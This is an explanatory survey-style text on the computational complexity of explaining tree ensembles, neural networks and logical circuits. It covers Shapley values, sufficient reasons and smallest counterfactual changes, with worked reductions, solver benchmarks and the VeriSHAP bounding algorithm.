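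The hardness claims for boosted trees in these two columns are mistaken. The proof for minimum change required uses the test $x\ge2^j$ to read bit $j$ of a number, but the number 4, which is 100 in binary, passes the test $x\ge2$ although its middle bit is 0. A sum of trees that all test the same feature is constant between neighbouring thresholds. Evaluating it once in each interval gives its minimum and maximum, and weighting the values by the intervals' probabilities gives its average. There is at most one more interval than there are tests in the trees, so this takes polynomial time. Explainable boosting machines belong in the same row of the table as splines. This argument does not extend to ordinary boosted trees, which test many features together.

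Bassan and colleagues also study whether a feature can ever affect the decision. Deciding this is coNP-complete for yes/no features, as in the dummy player problem, but takes polynomial time for splines with real-valued inputs. Suppose each feature in the rule $2x_1+2x_2+x_3\ge4$ can take any value from 0 to 1. The first two terms can then add up to 3.5, and $x_3$ determines the outcome. More generally, unless the model gives every input the same decision, the other terms can bring the sum close enough to the threshold for any varying component to matter.

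One suggestion for the hard cases is to divide features into a few ranges and round the coefficients. Developers of GAMs often divide features into ranges before training, and the explanations are then exact for the model they use. If either step is applied after training, it changes the model, and the explanations are exact only for the simplified version.

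## Random forests and boosted trees

Most tree-based models in use combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and combines their votes. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. These ensembles are still among the strongest predictors for many tasks with tabular data, according to *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026).

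Two published results on Shapley values for random forests seem to contradict each other because they concern different outputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues list random forests among the models whose Shapley values take polynomial time to compute when features are independent, which holds when the output is the sum or average of the trees. Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*, prove that the computation is #P-hard when the output is the class that wins the vote.

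### Adding up the trees or taking a vote

A forest of three trees can represent the lender's rule. Tree A votes to accept if $x_1=1$, tree B votes to accept if $x_2=1$ or $x_3=1$, and tree C always votes to reject. At least two trees vote to accept exactly when $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) holds.

Suppose we explain the share of trees that vote to accept. Shapley values are linear in the output, so we can compute them for each tree separately and take the average. For the applicant (1,1,1), income gets 1/2 in tree A, the home and the guarantor get 1/8 each in tree B, and every feature gets zero in tree C. Dividing by three gives 1/6 for income and 1/24 each for the home and the guarantor.

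| Output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes to accept | 1/6 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| Decision by majority | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |

When a forest averages its trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values, so a hundred trees take only a hundred times as much computation as one. Van den Broeck and colleagues' proof for forests relies only on this linearity. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that the proof implicitly assumes regression. A majority vote compares the sum of the trees' votes with a cut-off, so the Shapley values of the decision are no longer averages of the trees' Shapley values.

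To prove hardness, Huang and Marques-Silva start with a logical formula that joins $t$ clauses with AND, where each clause is an OR of features or their negations. They build one small tree per clause, which votes to accept if the clause is true and to reject otherwise, and add $t-1$ trees that always vote to reject. The forest accepts by $t$ votes to $t-1$ if every clause is true, and otherwise rejects because at least $t$ trees vote to reject. The lender's forest is built this way from the clauses $x_1$ and ($x_2$ OR $x_3$), with one tree that always rejects.

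The forest accepts exactly the inputs that make the formula true. By local accuracy, we can count these inputs using the forest's Shapley values, so computing those values is #P-hard. The proof extends to boosted trees, because we can replace each tree in a voting forest with one copy per class that outputs 1 when the original tree votes for that class and 0 otherwise. It also extends to the forests in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, which give each tree's vote a weight.

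Baseline SHAP has the same problem. Marzouk and colleagues add a feature $g$ to the formula and let each clause's tree accept only if the clause is true and $g=1$. They explain the input (1,…,1) with the reference (0,…,0). Revealing a set $S$ of the other features sets them to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. Revealing $g$ as well changes the decision exactly when this assignment satisfies the formula, so the score of $g$ is positive if the formula is satisfiable and zero if it is not. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within 50% of the true score would distinguish these cases, so an approximation scheme is unlikely too. Sampling random orders of the features still gives estimates with a small absolute error.

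TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for each tree and adds them up, so common software explains the trees' combined output. For a random forest in scikit-learn, this is the average of the trees' class probabilities. For a boosted classifier with two classes, it is normally the log-odds. If the log-odds are converted to a probability, computing the Shapley values is #P-hard again, because boosted trees with one test each can represent any logistic regression on yes/no features.

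Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that the existing implementations must be problematic for forests that classify, since exact polynomial-time scores would imply P = NP. This is true if users take the scores to explain the chosen class, but TreeSHAP's interventional scores are exact as explanations of the sum of the trees' outputs. The scores for the class and for the sum can differ. Suppose two of three trees test only income and the third tests only whether the applicant has a guarantor. Income alone then determines the majority, so the guarantor's score for the decision is zero. If the applicant has a guarantor, the guarantor's score for the share of votes is 1/6.

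The term "soft voting" can hide this distinction because it is used in two ways. Marzouk and colleagues report that Shapley values are easier to compute for soft-voting ensembles than for hard-voting ones, but they use "soft voting" to mean that the explained output is the score itself. Khouna and colleagues use the term for ensembles that add up the trees' confidence scores and then choose the class with the highest total. Computing Shapley values for that choice is #P-hard, even though the votes are fractional.

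### The smallest change

A counterfactual has to change the class, so explaining the sum of the trees' outputs instead won't work. Minimum change required is NP-complete for voting forests, as it is for logical formulas, because small trees can encode a formula's clauses. The hardness proof for formulas relies on the difficulty of deciding whether a formula accepts at least one input.

The problem stays hard even when we know one input that the forest accepts and one that it rejects, as we usually do for a trained forest. Take a network of roads between towns, and give each town a yes/no feature that equals 1 if the town has a guard. For each road, build a tree that accepts if at least one of its two end towns has a guard, then add always-rejecting trees as before. The forest accepts (1,…,1) and rejects (0,…,0). The smallest change that turns (0,…,0) into an accepted input corresponds to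 the fewest guards that cover every road. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with voting ensembles. Some of the entries for trees come from Ordyniak and colleagues.

| Problem | One tree | Voting trees | One linear classifier | Voting linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
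| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete | Polynomial | Sigma-2-complete |
| Shapley values, independent features | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Combining models into an ensemble raises the complexity most for finding a smallest sufficient reason, which goes from polynomial time for one linear classifier to Sigma-2-complete for an ensemble of them. Earlier proofs that this problem is Sigma-2-hard had a technical gap, which Bassan and colleagues close. The complexity doesn't increase for neural networks, because a single network can contain several others and combine their votes.

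### Smaller trees

Bassan and colleagues prove that limiting the size of each tree does not make any of these problems tractable. Satisfiability is NP-complete even when each clause has only three variables, and a tree with three tests can represent such a clause. A long formula therefore becomes a forest of many small trees.

Two tests per tree are enough for hardness, as the guards show. Counting the inputs that such forests accept is also #P-hard, by Provan and Ball's theorem on clauses with two variables.

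The problems become easy when each tree has one test and the features are yes/no. Each tree's vote depends on a single feature, so the forest is a weighted threshold whose weights are counts of trees. The ranking method for linear models finds the smallest change. Because the weights are small whole numbers, a table of partial sums gives the Shapley values of the vote in polynomial time.

### Fewer trees

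Reducing the number of trees makes explanations easier to compute. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the combination of leaves determines the vote. With $k$ trees of $L$ leaves each, there are at most $L^k$ combinations. Three trees with 8 leaves each give at most 512.

Ordyniak and colleagues use this to merge a forest into a single tree. They attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf gets the majority decision of the leaves along its path. In the lender's forest, tree A has two leaves, tree B has three and tree C has one, so the merged tree has six. The methods for single trees can then find the smallest change and, if the features are independent, the Shapley values of the vote.

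For a fixed number of trees, this takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, as it is for a single tree, but Bassan and colleagues show that the problem's complexity drops from Sigma-2 to NP. To find this reason, we can list all the subset-minimal contrastive reasons of the merged tree and use a satisfiability solver to find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each.

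The number of leaf combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees $k$. Ten trees with 8 leaves each can have about a billion combinations, and a hundred such trees about $2\cdot10^{90}$. Many combinations are impossible, for example because they require an income both above and below 30,000, so the true number of regions can be much smaller. Still, Bassan and colleagues' advice to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones is useful only for ensembles much smaller than the usual hundred trees or more.

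Even a better algorithm probably can't avoid the exponent $k$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that is a fixed power of the input's size multiplied by some function of the parameter, here $k$. The function can grow very fast, but the power can't depend on $k$. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that minimum change required is W[1]-hard in the number of trees, which means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding cliques, groups of vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another. Most researchers believe that no fixed-parameter algorithm for finding cliques exists.

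In their proof, each vertex of the graph has one of $q$ colours, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex of each colour. Every vertex is a feature, and every pair of colours gets one tree. That tree accepts if the input selects exactly one vertex of each of the two colours and an edge connects them. With enough added trees that always reject, the forest accepts only when the trees for all the pairs accept, which means the selected vertices form the clique. A clique of 10 vertices takes 45 trees for the pairs and 44 that always reject. A larger graph with the same number of colours needs bigger trees, but not more of them.

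The same analysis applies to other limits on the forest or on the explanation. In this table, $n$ is the number of features.

| What is small | Minimum change required for voting trees |
|---|---|
| Each tree | NP-complete, even with two tests per tree |
| The number of trees, $k$ | About $L^k$ steps; W[1]-hard |
| The number of trees and the size of each | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| The number of changed features, $c$ | About $n^c$ tests; W[1]-hard, even with two tests per tree |
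| The number of trees and of changed features | W[1]-hard |

The third row also covers some trees with many leaves, because Ordyniak and colleagues count a tree as small if it has few accepting leaves or few rejecting leaves. For example, a tree that approves applicants at only three leaves is small even if it has hundreds of rejecting leaves.

The $n^c$ tests in the fourth row come from trying every set of at most $c$ features, which works for any model that is quick to evaluate. With 50 features, a computer can quickly check all 20,875 ways to change one to three of them. The W[1]-hardness suggests that no method is much faster in general for larger changes.

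### Two linear models

Explaining an ensemble of just two linear classifiers is already computationally hard. Bassan and colleagues prove this by reduction from the subset-sum problem, which Amir and colleagues encoded in a model and its realism test. One classifier accepts if $\sum a_ix_i\ge t$, and the other if $\sum a_ix_i\le t$. If the ensemble needs more than half of the votes to accept, both classifiers must accept, so the sum must equal $t$. For the weights 2, 1 and 1 and the target 2, the ensemble accepts only (1,0,0) and (0,1,1).

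A leaf in a tree restricts each feature separately, whereas a linear inequality involves all the features at once. We can therefore check whether one input can reach a given leaf in each of several trees just by comparing the leaves' requirements feature by feature. Finding an input that satisfies two linear inequalities can require a search through exponentially many combinations of feature values.

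As in the earlier knapsack proofs, the hardness for two classifiers depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a table indexed by both classifiers' partial sums solves the problem in polynomial time. The hardness also depends on the features being yes/no. If features can take any value in a range and the goal is to minimize the total distance moved, linear programming finds the nearest input that satisfies both inequalities. When many linear classifiers vote, the problem stays hard even with small weights, because a clause such as $x_2$ OR $x_3$ is itself a linear classifier with small weights, $x_2+x_3\ge1$.

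### Exact solvers in practice

Many programs for finding counterfactuals in forests use heuristics, which may recommend much larger changes than necessary. Khouna and colleagues report that these changes can be more than ten times as large as the minimum. For example, an applicant who needs another 1,000 in income might hear that she needs another 10,000. Exact solvers guarantee the smallest change, and they often run in acceptable time even though the problem is NP-complete.

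A solver can treat the search for a contrastive explanation as a set of linked choices. For each numerical feature, it chooses one of the intervals between neighbouring thresholds in the forest. The trees treat all values in an interval alike, so the solver doesn't need to consider them separately when predicting the class. It also chooses one leaf in each tree, consistent with the intervals, and requires the total score of the desired class to exceed that of every other class. Subject to these constraints, it minimizes a measure of how much the features change. Fixing one feature's interval eliminates incompatible leaves in every tree at once, so the solver can discard huge numbers of combinations without examining them.

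Karimi and colleagues (2020) published an early solver that translated the search into a series of satisfiability problems, and tested it on three datasets with up to 14 features. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, used integer programming, which minimizes a quantity subject to linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Earlier integer programs had a yes/no variable for each leaf of each tree. Their program needs only one for each level of a tree, to record whether the input goes left or right, so a tree of depth 5 needs 5 variables instead of up to 32. It found optimal counterfactuals within seconds for datasets with over fifty features and ensembles with hundreds of trees.

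Khouna and colleagues compared this program with a new one based on constraint programming, which works directly with the intervals and logical conditions. They explained 250 decisions for each of ten datasets, which had 210 to 45,222 records. The times below are median seconds per decision, including problem setup, for random forests that add up the confidence scores of 100 trees of depth at most 5.

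| Dataset | Records | Features | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Constraint programming with realism test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 210 | 7 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 18.5 |
| Students Performance | 395 | 30 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 61.9 | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| Online News | 39,644 | 47 | 41.9 | 6.3 | 21.6 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 11 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

The number of records matters little, because the solver works with the trained forest rather than the data. Numerical features matter more, since they can have many thresholds. All 57 features in Spambase are numerical, compared with two of the 11 in Adult. Both programs proved their answers optimal for more than 99% of decisions within the 15-minute limit. Much of constraint programming's advantage comes from faster set-up, and the two programs perform similarly when set-up time is excluded.

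The last column adds the requirement that a second forest, which detects outliers, classify the altered input as normal. Without this requirement, only 18% of the counterfactuals for Seeds were realistic by that measure, compared with 96% for Adult. Adding it raised both figures to 100% and increased the range of median times across the ten datasets from 1.4–11.6 seconds to 9.3–43.4 seconds.

MaxSAT solvers are usually fastest when each tree casts one whole vote. They look for an assignment that satisfies all the mandatory clauses of a formula and minimizes the total weight of the optional clauses it violates. Raevskaya and Lehtonen applied them to forests in 2025, using mandatory clauses to encode the trees and the vote, and optional clauses to keep each feature at its present value. Khouna and colleagues extended the method to confidence scores, but it became inefficient because encoding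 sums of decimal numbers requires very large formulas.

Exact methods can also compute sufficient reasons quickly. Marques-Silva cites experiments on random forests in which logical solvers found subset-minimal sufficient reasons in less time than heuristic methods took to produce explanations.

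## Neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, $\mathrm{relu}(t)=\max(0,t)$. In a classifier, the last unit applies the function $\mathrm{step}$, which accepts the input if the final score is at least 0. The layers between the input and the last unit are the hidden layers.

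A network with no hidden layer is a perceptron, and the smallest input change that alters its decision is easy to find. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, finding the smallest change is NP-hard and computing Shapley values is #P-hard, and a single construction proves both results.

### Guards on roads

Take the towns and roads from the hardness proof for forests, where the feature $x_u$ equals 1 if town $u$ has a guard. We build a network with one hidden unit per road:

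$$f(x)=\mathrm{step}\Bigl(-\sum_{\text{roads }uv}\mathrm{relu}(1-x_u-x_v)\Bigr).$$

Each hidden unit outputs 1 if neither end of its road has a guard, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs is the number of unguarded roads. The network accepts exactly when this number is 0, which means that the towns with guards form a vertex cover, a set of towns that includes at least one end of every road.

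Suppose three towns are all connected to each other by roads. With no guards, all three roads are unguarded. A guard in one town leaves one road unguarded, and guards in two or more towns cover all the roads. The neural network therefore accepts four of the eight inputs.

The smallest change to the input (0,0,0) that leads to acceptance is the smallest vertex cover, which has two towns. Finding smallest vertex covers is NP-hard, so finding the smallest change is too.

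The average output is the number of vertex covers divided by $2^n$, which is 4/8 here. By local accuracy, the Shapley values for (1,1,1) add up to 1 − 1/2, which gives each town 1/6. Anyone who can compute these values can count vertex covers. Each road is a clause $x_u$ OR $x_v$, so counting vertex covers is #P-hard by Provan and Ball's theorem on clauses with two variables.

Every weight in this network is 0, 1 or −1, whereas the hardness proofs for perceptrons needed weights with many digits. Barceló and colleagues also note that counting completions stays #P-complete for networks with small whole-number weights.

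As with forests, the choice of output matters. Before the final step, the network's score is minus the number of unguarded roads. Shapley values are linear in the output, so we can explain each hidden unit separately and add the results. Each unit depends on only two features. For the input (1,1,1), every town has a Shapley value of 1/4. If features are independent, this approach works for any network with one hidden layer and small whole-number weights into that layer, because we can compute each unit's average from a table of partial sums.

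A second hidden layer removes this shortcut. If $s$ is the number of unguarded roads, the unit $\mathrm{relu}(1-s)$ outputs 1 when $s=0$ and 0 otherwise. The larger network's score then equals the decision, and its Shapley values are #P-hard to compute.

### Simulating logical circuits

The published proofs are less direct. Barceló and colleagues also use vertex covers to prove that minimum change required is NP-complete, but they first write the vertex cover problem as a logical formula and then translate the formula into a network. For counting, they translate arbitrary formulas into networks without using graphs.

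Their translation works for any logical circuit, which is a formula whose intermediate results can be reused. For inputs of 0 and 1, one ReLU unit can compute NOT or AND:

$$\text{NOT }x=\mathrm{relu}(1-x),\qquad x_1\text{ AND}\dots\text{AND }x_m=\mathrm{relu}\bigl(x_1+\dots+x_m-(m-1)\bigr).$$

An OR is true unless all its inputs are false, so NOT and AND units together can compute it. Since $\mathrm{relu}(y)=y$ when $y$ is 0 or 1, extra units can carry a value forward to the later layer that uses it. The last unit outputs $\mathrm{step}(2y-1)$, which turns the result $y$ into a decision.

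For the lender's rule, this gives four hidden layers.

| Layer | What its units compute | Values for the applicant (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income; no home; no guarantor | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Income; neither home nor guarantor | 1, 0 |
| 3 | Income; home or guarantor | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Income and (home or guarantor) | 1 |

The formula for vertex covers is also an AND of ORs, so the same translation gives it four hidden layers. We needed only one because $\mathrm{relu}(1-x_u-x_v)$ computes two NOTs and an AND in a single unit, and the final step checks all the roads at once.

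A network can also be translated into a circuit of polynomial size, because evaluating the network takes polynomial time and a circuit can carry out the same arithmetic. Explaining ReLU networks in general is therefore as hard as explaining arbitrary circuits, and fast exact methods require restricted networks, such as binarized networks of bounded width.

### Depth and small changes

Since one hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness, the usual complexity classes can't show whether deeper networks are harder to explain. Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity to look for a difference, taking the number $k$ of changed features as the parameter.

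Small vertex covers are easy to find, so they don't help here. A search can start with any road that has no guard at either end. One of its ends must get a guard, so the search tries each in turn, and repeats this with other roads until every road is covered or the guards run out. With 10 guards, this creates at most 1,024 cases, however many towns there are.

Cliques are harder to find. For a graph with $n$ vertices, consider the network that accepts if

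$$\sum_u x_u-n\sum_{\text{unconnected }uv}\mathrm{relu}(x_u+x_v-1)\ \ge\ k.$$

A single unconnected pair lowers the score by $n$ points, so the network accepts only cliques with at least $k$ vertices. Changing at most $k$ features of the all-zeros input can therefore produce an accepted input if and only if the graph has a clique of size $k$. This makes minimum change required W[1]-hard in the number of changes, again with one hidden layer.

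Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale, the W(Maj) hierarchy, to separate shallow networks from deep ones. Level $t$ is based on circuits of depth $t$ made only of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change required for networks with $3t+3$ layers is at least as hard as level $t$ and no harder than level $3t+7$. The problem is therefore within level 10 for networks with 6 layers and hard for level 11 for networks with 36 layers. If every level is strictly harder than the one below, the problem is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6.

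The theorem applies to networks in which the number of digits in each weight is at most about the logarithm of the number of neurons. It is only weak evidence that adding layers makes a particular network harder to explain, and it doesn't show a difference between 6 layers and 12.

### Baseline SHAP and other kinds of network

Baseline SHAP involves no average over a population, but computing it for ReLU networks is still as hard as counting the inputs they accept, which is #P-hard. This follows from a theorem of Kara, Olteanu and Suciu, which applies because replacing each feature of a ReLU network with an OR of several new ones gives another ReLU network.

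Marzouk and colleagues use the dummy player problem to prove hardness for both sigmoid and recurrent networks. A sigmoid unit's output changes smoothly instead of jumping between no and yes, so a sigmoid network can only approximate a weighted vote. The reduction therefore checks whether a voter's score exceeds a small positive number $\varepsilon$, which happens exactly when the voter can affect some outcome and so is not a dummy. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing these scores would imply P = coNP.

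A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden units with the same weights at each step. With ReLU units and a final yes/no output, it can add up votes as it reads them and reproduce the result of the vote exactly. A voter's score is then positive exactly when the voter is not a dummy, that is, when their vote can change the result.

For recurrent networks, interventional SHAP is NP-hard even when features are independent. Marzouk and colleagues prove this by reduction from the closest string problem, which is to decide whether some string differs from each string on a list in at most $k$ places. For 000, 011 and 101 with $k=1$, the string 001 works. A recurrent network can count the mismatches with every listed string and accept if no count exceeds $k$. Under the uniform distribution, the Shapley values of a rejected input add up to minus the network's average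 output, which is zero only if the network rejects every string of that length. Computing these values therefore solves the closest string problem.

### Nearly smallest changes

If the smallest change is too hard to find, one that is nearly as small might be enough. In the guard problem, we can easily find a vertex cover at most twice the minimum size by repeatedly choosing an unguarded road and placing guards at both ends, until every road is guarded. The chosen roads share no towns, so every vertex cover needs at least one separate guard for each of them, and this method uses two.

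This doesn't work for networks in general. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues on ReLU networks with $n$ neurons. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different output to within a factor smaller than roughly $\ln n$. Distance here is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all features.

Artelt and colleagues prove a much larger gap for a different objective. They study networks that output a number, and use the weighted objective of Wachter and colleagues with a squared error:

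$$\bigl(h(z)-y'\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\theta(x,z).$$

Here $h$ is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and yes/no inputs, and $y'$ is the desired output. The quantity to minimize is $\theta$, such as the number of changed features, which never exceeds some polynomial in the network's size. If P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial $p$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of $\theta$ within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the minimum, where $n$ is the number of nodes.

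The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 0 if the formula is true and at least a large number $M$ if it is false. For the lender's rule, such a network could be

$$h(z)=M\,\mathrm{relu}(1-z_1)+M\,\mathrm{relu}(1-z_2-z_3).$$

With the target 0 and $\lambda=1$, the input (0,0,0) has an objective value of $4M^2$. Changing it to (1,1,0) reduces this to 2, one for each change. In general, every input that misses the target has a value of at least $M^2$. If $M^2$ is larger than the maximum number of changes times the guaranteed factor, the algorithm has to hit the target whenever that is possible, and so solves satisfiability. $M=101$ is enough to rule out a factor of 100 with 100 inputs. Ruling out an exponential factor requires an exponentially large $M$, but such an $M$ has only polynomially many digits.

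This exponential gap comes from the penalty for missing the target, not from the size of the change. A lender usually knows some accepted applicants and can use one of them as a counterfactual. If all feature changes count equally, this counterfactual changes at most $n$ times as many features as necessary, where $n$ is now the number of features.

Guaranteeing much better than a factor of $n$ is still hard, even with a known counterfactual. Take a formula with 100 variables that is false when they are all 0, and add 10,000 extra features. For each clause, build the unit

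$$\mathrm{relu}\Bigl(1-\text{number of true terms in the clause}-\frac{\text{number of extra features equal to 1}}{10{,}000}\Bigr),$$

and let the network accept if every unit outputs 0. Setting all the extra features to 1 always works. From the all-zeros input, a change of at most 100 features works if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise the smallest change has 10,000. An algorithm that always came within a factor of less than 100 would therefore solve satisfiability, and adding more extra features rules out larger factors.

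### Gradient search

Gradient search on the weighted objective keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input. At each step, the search computes how a small change in each feature would affect the objective, then moves the input slightly in the direction that lowers the objective most. Each step takes little computation even for a large network, but the search can stop at a poor solution when a better one exists.

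For example, the lender's network from the first section accepts if $x_1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x_2-x_3)\ge1$. For the applicant (1,1,1), the ReLU's input is −1, so slightly lowering $x_2$ or $x_3$ doesn't change the score. The search therefore lowers only $x_1$. With the earlier costs of 5 for income and 1 for each other feature, it misses the lowest-cost counterfactual, (1,0,0).

Rounding causes another problem. For the three towns, gradient search from (0,0,0) raises all three features equally until it reaches (½,½,½), which the network accepts. We can't place half a guard, so we have to round. Rounding down gives (0,0,0), which the network rejects, and rounding up gives (1,1,1), which uses three guards when two are enough.

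If the features could take any value from 0 to 1, (½,½,½) would be a valid counterfactual, and its total distance of 1.5 would be the smallest possible. But finding the nearest accepted input is still NP-hard in general with continuous features. We can add a penalty of $x-\mathrm{relu}(2x-1)$ for each feature, which is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and positive in between, so that the network accepts only inputs whose features are all 0 or 1.

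Artelt and colleagues do not extend their approximation theorem to continuous features, and say it remains unclear how close many gradient methods come to the optimum. The most popular methods for categorical features are evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a pool of candidate inputs and keep the best. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the closest one, since heuristics that stop at local minima often give useful explanations.

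### Certifying a smallest change

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given region. Suppose gradient search finds a counterfactual with $k$ changes. If a verifier proves that no input with at most $k-1$ changes gets a different decision, the counterfactual is as small as possible.

Verifiers usually start by computing bounds on the output. The simplest method passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. For the three towns, if each feature can range from 0 to 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1. The number of unguarded roads then lies between 0 and 3, a range too wide to prove anything.

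Linear bounds keep track of how the units depend on the features. Since $\mathrm{relu}(t)\ge t$,

$$\sum_{\text{roads }uv}\mathrm{relu}(1-x_u-x_v)\ \ge\ 3-2(x_1+x_2+x_3).$$

With at most one guard, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the network rejects. Two guards are therefore the smallest change, and this proof does not require checking inputs one by one.

For larger problems, these bounds are often too loose. If five towns are all connected to each other, the smallest vertex cover has four towns. The same bound is $10-4k$ for $k$ guards, which rules out two guards but not three. The verifier then has to branch, for example by splitting the inputs into those with and without a guard in town 1, and compute new bounds for each case. It may need exponentially many cases. If it runs out of time, the bound still shows that at least three changes are necessary, which limits how much larger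 a known counterfactual can be than the smallest one.

### Bounds on exact Shapley values

Researchers have used verifiers for explanations that depend on whether a change to the input within some region can alter the decision. Shapley values are harder to compute because they average over exponentially many feature sets. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriSHAP, an algorithm that applies bounds and branching to the feature sets. It gives a lower and an upper bound for each exact Shapley value and can narrow them as far as time and memory allow.

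To score feature $i$, VeriSHAP divides the sets of other features into branches. Each branch requires certain features to be in the set, excludes certain others, and leaves the rest open. If a branch fixes $s$ features and requires $r$ of them to be in the set, its total Shapley weight is

$$\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}.$$

The weight of a branch is the share of feature orders in which the required features come before $i$ and the excluded ones come after it. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest amounts that $i$ could add to any set in the branch, multiplies each by this weight, and sums each over the branches.

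For the lender's applicant, income adds 3/8 when nothing else is known and 1/2 otherwise. The calculation below assumes that the bounds for each branch are as tight as possible.

| Branches | Bounds on the score of $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| All sets together | 3/8 to 1/2 |
| Home known; home unknown | 7/16 to 1/2 |
| Home known; only guarantor known; neither known | exactly 11/24 |

The third row doesn't split the sets that contain the home, because income adds 1/2 to all of them. VeriSHAP avoids listing every set by stopping early like this.

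To compute bounds for a branch, VeriSHAP gives each feature a number $m_j$ that is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is unknown. It lets every $m_j$ not fixed by the branch take any value from 0 to 1 and feeds the network the mixture $m_jx_j+(1-m_j)z_j$, where $x$ is the input being explained and $z$ is a record from the data. Linear bounds on the output over all these mixtures also hold for the actual sets of known features, since these are the cases where every $m_j$ is 0 or 1. For a linear model, the bounds are exact before any branching. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so the bounds can become exact once a branch lies inside one region.

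Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small networks trained on tabular data, using interventional SHAP with 100 background records and a 48 GB graphics processor. They compared it with a program from the SHAP software that goes through every set. The times below are medians over ten inputs, in seconds. A margin of 10% means each bound differs from the midpoint between the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the program ran out of memory or took more than 600 seconds.

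| Dataset | Features | Neurons per hidden layer | Every set | VeriSHAP, 10% margin | VeriSHAP, 1% margin | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
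| Breast Cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 | – | – |

VeriSHAP's advantage in computing exact values may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the older program ran out of memory, not time. It took 9 seconds for German's million sets. At that rate, a version that worked in batches would need about five minutes for Auto's 33 million sets, which is close to VeriSHAP's time. Sonar would take about 300,000 years, so only bounds are feasible for it.

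A 10% margin can be too wide to be useful when there are many features. If Sonar's 60 scores add up to roughly the network's output, the average score is less than 2% of that output, so with a 10% margin it may not even be clear whether a feature's score is positive or negative. In a separate test on one Sonar input, VeriSHAP reduced the margin to 1.13% within 400 seconds.

VeriSHAP also computed exact scores for a small convolutional network on an image of a handwritten digit in 34 seconds. The features were 64 square patches of the image, which have more than $10^{19}$ subsets. The computation was possible because the network's output stayed the same across many of these subsets. The reference image was all black, and much of a handwritten digit's image is also black, so revealing a black patch changes nothing.

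Running time depends less on a network's size than on the function it computes. On the Mushroom dataset, it grew only in proportion to the number of parameters as the hidden layer grew to 32,768 neurons, probably because most of these networks had learned similar decision boundaries. Replacing the ReLU units of the eight-neuron network with tanh units, which are curved everywhere, raised the time to compute exact scores from 25 to 670 seconds. VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with 28 to 58 features, including one whose network had two hidden layers of four neurons each.

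Users can often recognize such cases early from the width of the first bounds. Boetius and colleagues found a correlation of 0.956, on logarithmic scales, between this width and the number of branches needed to reach a 10% margin. The exact scores can also be used to test sampling methods, which produce a single estimate much faster but give no guaranteed bounds.

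## Logical circuits, automata and tensor networks

Shapley values are also easy to compute for some classes of models broader than decision trees. Any classifier with yes/no features can be written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. If the gates have two properties, which decision trees guarantee, one pass through the circuit gives the Shapley values for independent features. Some models that process features in sequence compute their output as a product of small matrices, which makes interventional Shapley values easy to compute even when features are correlated.

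### Deterministic and decomposable circuits

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, use the example of a conference that accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep result or both a new framework and nice applications. Their circuit computes

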